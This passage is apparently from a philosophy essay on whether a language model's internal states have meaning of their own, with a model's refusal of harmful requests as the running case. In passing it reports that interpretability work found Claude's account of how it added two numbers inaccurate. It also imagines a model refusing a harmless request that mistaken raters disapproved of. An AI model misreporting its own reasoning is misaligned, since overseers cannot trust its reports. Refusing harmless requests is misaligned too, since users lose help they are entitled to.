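If researchers ran that test and the refusal went away, Searle could accept the result and still deny that the model refused because it took the request to be harmful, since his fifth premise is that computers have no intrinsic content. He supported this premise with a thought experiment about a man who follows rules that someone else wrote. A language model's rules instead develop during training on human text and human ratings, so philosophers have asked again whether a machine's states can mean anything apart from what people read into them.

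### Bats, boots and Peano

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, rely on two premises.

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of the right kind.

They conclude that nothing a language model writes has a literal meaning.

In their main example for the first premise, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could mean anything under some possible convention, and a speaker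 has to adopt one convention rather than another.

These intentions can be very simple. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. She intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak. This account assumes that a thought's content helps explain what people say, so using it to prove that content causes behaviour would be circular.

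Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise. The letters of "bat" get the same vector whichever kind of bat a text is about. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any intentions it has would be to predict tokens. The same type of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they argue that nothing in its vectors records which kind of data it has received.

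The point about vectors is true only of the network's input. Later layers update the activation at "bat" using the words before it, so the activation will differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. If such a difference affects what the model writes next, and the model's states have content at all, the difference plays much the same part as Sita's two concepts. The second premise therefore depends on whether the model's states have content, which Searle's fifth premise was supposed to settle.

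A better argument concerns an imaginary language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced texts with the same statistics as ours, a model trained on those texts would learn the same weights and give the same replies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs are not sensitive to meaning. They use this against Lederman and Mahowald, who compare language models with photocopiers. A photocopier intends nothing, and its copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning only because the copier preserves the one Carson gave the text.

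The English\* case resembles Twin Earth, with a model in Oscar's place. Texts written about XYZ in 1750 could have matched texts about H₂O word for word, and a model would have learned the same weights from either. But Oscar and his twin also have identical brains, and few philosophers infer that their beliefs are about nothing. The example is a reason to doubt that content has effects of its own, in people as well as models, but a much weaker reason to doubt that models have any content.

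Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can inherit its reference from a community. In a version of their example, Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false. She still refers to Peano, because she picked up the name from people whose use of it traces back to him. Language models also learn from words whose use traces back to the things they name.

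Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name no longer refers to the emperor when they call the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that Lucy must at least intend to use "Peano" as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that such an intention would have to be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it. If a model continues texts as people would, then unlike the aardvark's owner it has not given the name a new use, which is some reason to think the name keeps its old reference.

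Searle could concede that a language model's words refer to things, because the words in a book do too, although nothing inside the book thinks. To explain why a model refuses a request, we cite a state inside it, but the meaning of the words it writes does not establish that this state has any content of its own.

### A dog in the yard and a thermometer

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies Searle's distinction to language models directly, as part of an argument about moral responsibility.

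1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to treat its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Models based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to treat actions as their own.
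5. So these models are not morally responsible for what they do.

The conclusion could be true even if models have intrinsic content, because they might still be unable to treat their actions as their own. The fourth premise is the important one for Searle's purposes. Keshet contrasts a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that wrongly reads 22°C. The person has made a mistake, but the thermometer has only malfunctioned, and its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer, because training rewards them for matching statistical regularities in text, and because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

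The network computes its activations before the random draw, so the draw is no evidence of what those activations represent. The reward also doesn't determine what a system learns in order to obtain it. Natural selection, for example, favours reproduction, but it has produced animals that can see. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about predicting the next token. They cite a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge.

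In contrasting mistakes with malfunctions, Keshet also assumes that they differ in kind. Dretske would disagree, because on his account a mistake occurs when a state fails to perform the function that learning gave it. If training gives a model's states such functions, the model can make mistakes.

### What gradient descent selects

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a language model has intrinsic meaning, which they define as meaning that does not depend on interpretation. This is close to Searle's usage, but they do not require a mind or consciousness. On their account, a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if learning or selection preserved the state because it carried this information. The link can be indirect. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others, but their thoughts are still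 about uranium. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that what matters is a connection to things in the world but maintains that nobody has yet explained how language models could have one.

The requirement about learning is a broader form of Dretske's idea that learning recruits a state because of what it indicates. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights, can be compared with this step by step. During the first stage of training, the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next in a text. The training software calculates the loss, −log *p*, which is large when *p* is small. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Consider a weight *w* that links a state with activation *a* to the score for the correct token. In the simplest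 version of the method, the change in this weight is

Δ*w* = *η* *a* (1 − *p*)

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The weight changes only if the state was active, and it changes more when the model had given the correct token a low probability. If *a* is 1 and *η* is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.008 when *p* was 0.2 but by only 0.001 when *p* was 0.9. The weights that link the same state to other tokens fall. As in the sea slug, a state gains control over an output because of what it coincided with.

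However, the bird in Dretske's example already had a state that monarchs caused, and learning changed only what the state did. Gradient descent adjusts both the weights that produce a state and the weights that determine its effects, so the state and its effects develop together. Early in training, a model may not yet have a state indicating monarchs, or harm, that learning could recruit.

The stage of training also affects what a state is selected for. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people have heard the news. A model trained only on text should still predict "Warsaw", because that is what people will write. After this first stage, developers often train a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second network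 learns to predict which reply they prefer, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights.

| | Predicting the next word | Training on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What the feedback measures | The probability of the token that actually came next | How much people would like the whole reply, as a second network predicts it |
| Why training preserves a state | It makes the actual next token more probable | It makes preferred replies more probable |
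| "Warsaw" after the move to Kraków | A success while most people still write it | A failure if the people comparing replies know about the move |

Williams concludes that the first stage of training favours probable text, whether or not it is true, while the later stage can favour replies because they are true or appropriate.

Training a model to refuse fits Dretske's account better than training it to predict the next word. If Anthropic's suggestion about Claude is right, features for particular dangers existed before later training connected them to refusals. Like the bird's state, those features would have indicated something before they gained control over behaviour. A harmful request is also closer to the model than most things people write about, because it is part of the model's input. The word "coconut", by contrast, often appears when no coconut is near the writer, which weakens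 the link between a state that follows the word and actual coconuts. The danger behind a request can still lie outside the input, as the gas from mixing bleach and ammonia does.

But the model learns about harm only indirectly. The monarch's poison made the bird sick and so changed its brain directly. A model's bad advice during training doesn't cause the harm itself, so harm can affect the weights only through what people believe is harmful and through another network that imitates their preferences. A state that leads to refusals might therefore represent harm, or it might represent what those people disapprove of.

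Suppose the raters who compare a model's replies during training wrongly believed that vinegar and baking soda produce a toxic gas, and the model learned to refuse requests to mix them. The model has learned a mistake if its state represents harm, but not if it represents the raters' disapproval. Shea would ask which of the two explains why training preserved the state. Disapproval is the more direct cause, but developers tell raters to look for harm, and many of the requests they see really are harmful. The harmfulness of requests therefore also helps explain the training, though less directly than the poison explains the bird's learning.

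In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière call training of this kind their most straightforward case. They are more tentative about training on prediction alone, and find the case for it most convincing in narrow domains such as board games. Some networks trained only to predict legal moves have developed states that track the position on the board and affect which moves they predict.

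A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that people also tune the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers until the controllers work well. If tuning were enough for content, the controllers would have it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they do not claim that content requires a mind. But Kryszak also emphasized that people judge what counts as success for both controllers and language models, which suggests that any content comes from people.

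Whether a language model's meaning is its own depends on what it means for content to come from people. On the repaired version of Searle's test, content is intrinsic if it does not depend on anyone's attitude towards the state that has it. The people who compare a model's replies have attitudes towards the replies, not towards an activation in the middle of the network, which they have never seen. Similarly, an owner who rewards a dog for sitting teaches it what "sit" means without deciding what any state of its brain represents. People can therefore cause a state to have a content without giving it that content by interpreting it.

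### Colours and capital cities

A model trained only on text might also acquire content because its states mirror the structure of the world. Williams examines this possibility, which relies on the kind of resemblance that O'Brien found in the thermostat. In one study, researchers compared the activations that BERT and two similar models produced for colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest.

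Such matches are easy to find. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When the team corrected for this, many of the matches other researchers had reported between models disappeared. Even a non-accidental match might have a different explanation. Words for similar colours occur in similar sentences, so the activations may reflect patterns in the text and match the colours only as a side effect.

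Williams therefore requires that the model's later processing respond to the relations among its states, and that the match between these relations and the world help explain the model's success. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provided some evidence that models meet the first requirement. They found a vector that models add when they answer a question about Poland's capital with "Warsaw". Adding the same vector on other occasions could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

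There is less evidence about success. Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming its country. But these models had completed only the first stage of training, so Williams argues that the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the models were relying on patterns in the text.

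To find out, Williams suggests shifting the activations towards either the real pairs of countries and capitals or pairs that often occur together, such as Australia and Sydney, and seeing which change helps the model more. The real pairs could be more useful even to a model that only predicts text. To imitate someone bad at geography, for example, it might first work out the right answer and then depart from it. Williams thinks models trained only on text may represent the world, but that the experiments have not yet shown that they do.

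### Attempts to explain minds away

Some sceptics think such experiments are unnecessary because we already know what language models do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two arguments of this kind.

One objection is that explanations in terms of beliefs or reasoning are superfluous, because a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this objection works only if the two kinds of explanation compete and the mechanical one is better. Most people accept both psychological and neural explanations of human behaviour, so a sceptic has to explain why they would compete in a machine but not in a person. Predicting the next token can also involve reasoning, as when a model has to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". And matrix multiplication produces every answer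 a model gives, so citing it does not help us predict which answer the model will give.

Kim would reply that physical and mental explanations do compete, in people as well as in models. Grzankowski and colleagues mention this problem but do not solve it. They also accept that explaining a model's behaviour by its training sometimes makes a mental explanation unnecessary. For example, the many human reports of conscious experience in a model's training text may be enough to explain why it makes such reports itself.

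More specific mechanistic explanations can also compete with mental ones. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude added 36 and 59, and their findings counted against its claim to have carried the 1. Similarly, if researchers found that a refusal depended only on the word "bomb", we should stop saying that the model took the request to be harmful, though finding that the refusal depended on matrix multiplication would give us no reason to stop.

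The other argument is that a model has the wrong history to have a mind. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues wrote that text from a language model expresses no intention to communicate, because the model's training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may learn to represent people's states of mind to predict what people write or to give replies they prefer. They add that we rarely know which kinds of history a mental capacity requires.

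These replies put the burden of proof on the sceptic but do not establish that models have content. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only the modest position that it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs to models in an undemanding sense. On one such account, from Fodor, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right causal role. A state could meet both conditions even if its content did not give it that causal role.

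### Whose content it is and what it does

Suppose Searle is right that the state behind a model's refusal is about harm only because people interpret it that way. The refusal may still depend on the state's relation to harm. Training may have connected the state to refusals because it was active when requests were harmful, and would not have connected it if it had tracked politeness instead. The state's content would then be derived from people's interpretation, but the relation they pick out when they call it a representation of harm would explain why it produces refusals.

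Suppose instead that the model is conscious and has a thought about harm that meets all of Searle's conditions for intrinsic content. It might still refuse a request only because it contains the word "bomb". Or the physical state that carries the thought might cause the refusal, but not because the thought is about harm.

| | The refusal depends on the state's relation to harm | The refusal does not depend on it |
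|---|---|---|
| The content comes from people | Training connected the state to refusals because it followed harm, but the state is about harm only for its interpreters | People call the state "harm", but it only accompanies refusals |
| The content is the model's own | The model refuses because it takes the request to be harmful | The model has a thought about harm, but a particular word triggers the refusal |

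Searle would agree that an intrinsic thought might have no effect on behaviour, since his causal reality constraint also requires content to function causally. But he would resist saying that derived content explains the refusal. He could accept that the model's state correlates with harmful requests, as tree rings correlate with a tree's age, but his explanation of the refusal would refer to harm only when describing the thoughts of the people who trained the model.

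Searle could therefore agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about all the experiments, the weights and the training, and still disagree about whether a history of selection is enough for a state to be about something. The Chinese Room does not settle this, because someone who bases content on history can agree that running a program is not enough for meaning. On that view, an accidental exact copy of a model's weights would run the same program but, like Swampman, would have no content at first. Searle needs the connection principle to rule out content in the trained model, and his arguments for that principle are weak. Without it, his fifth premise has little support for trained networks.

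Rejecting the premise would not show that content causes refusals. Ludwig's objection about timing would still apply, and the English\* case makes a model's content seem as causally irrelevant as Oscar's.

A model's content might also be unlike ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models learn in ways alien to us and may divide up the world differently, even though people wrote the text they learn from. If so, a model's own content could cause it to refuse a request, but the explanation "it took the request to be harmful" could still be false, because the content was something we have no word for.
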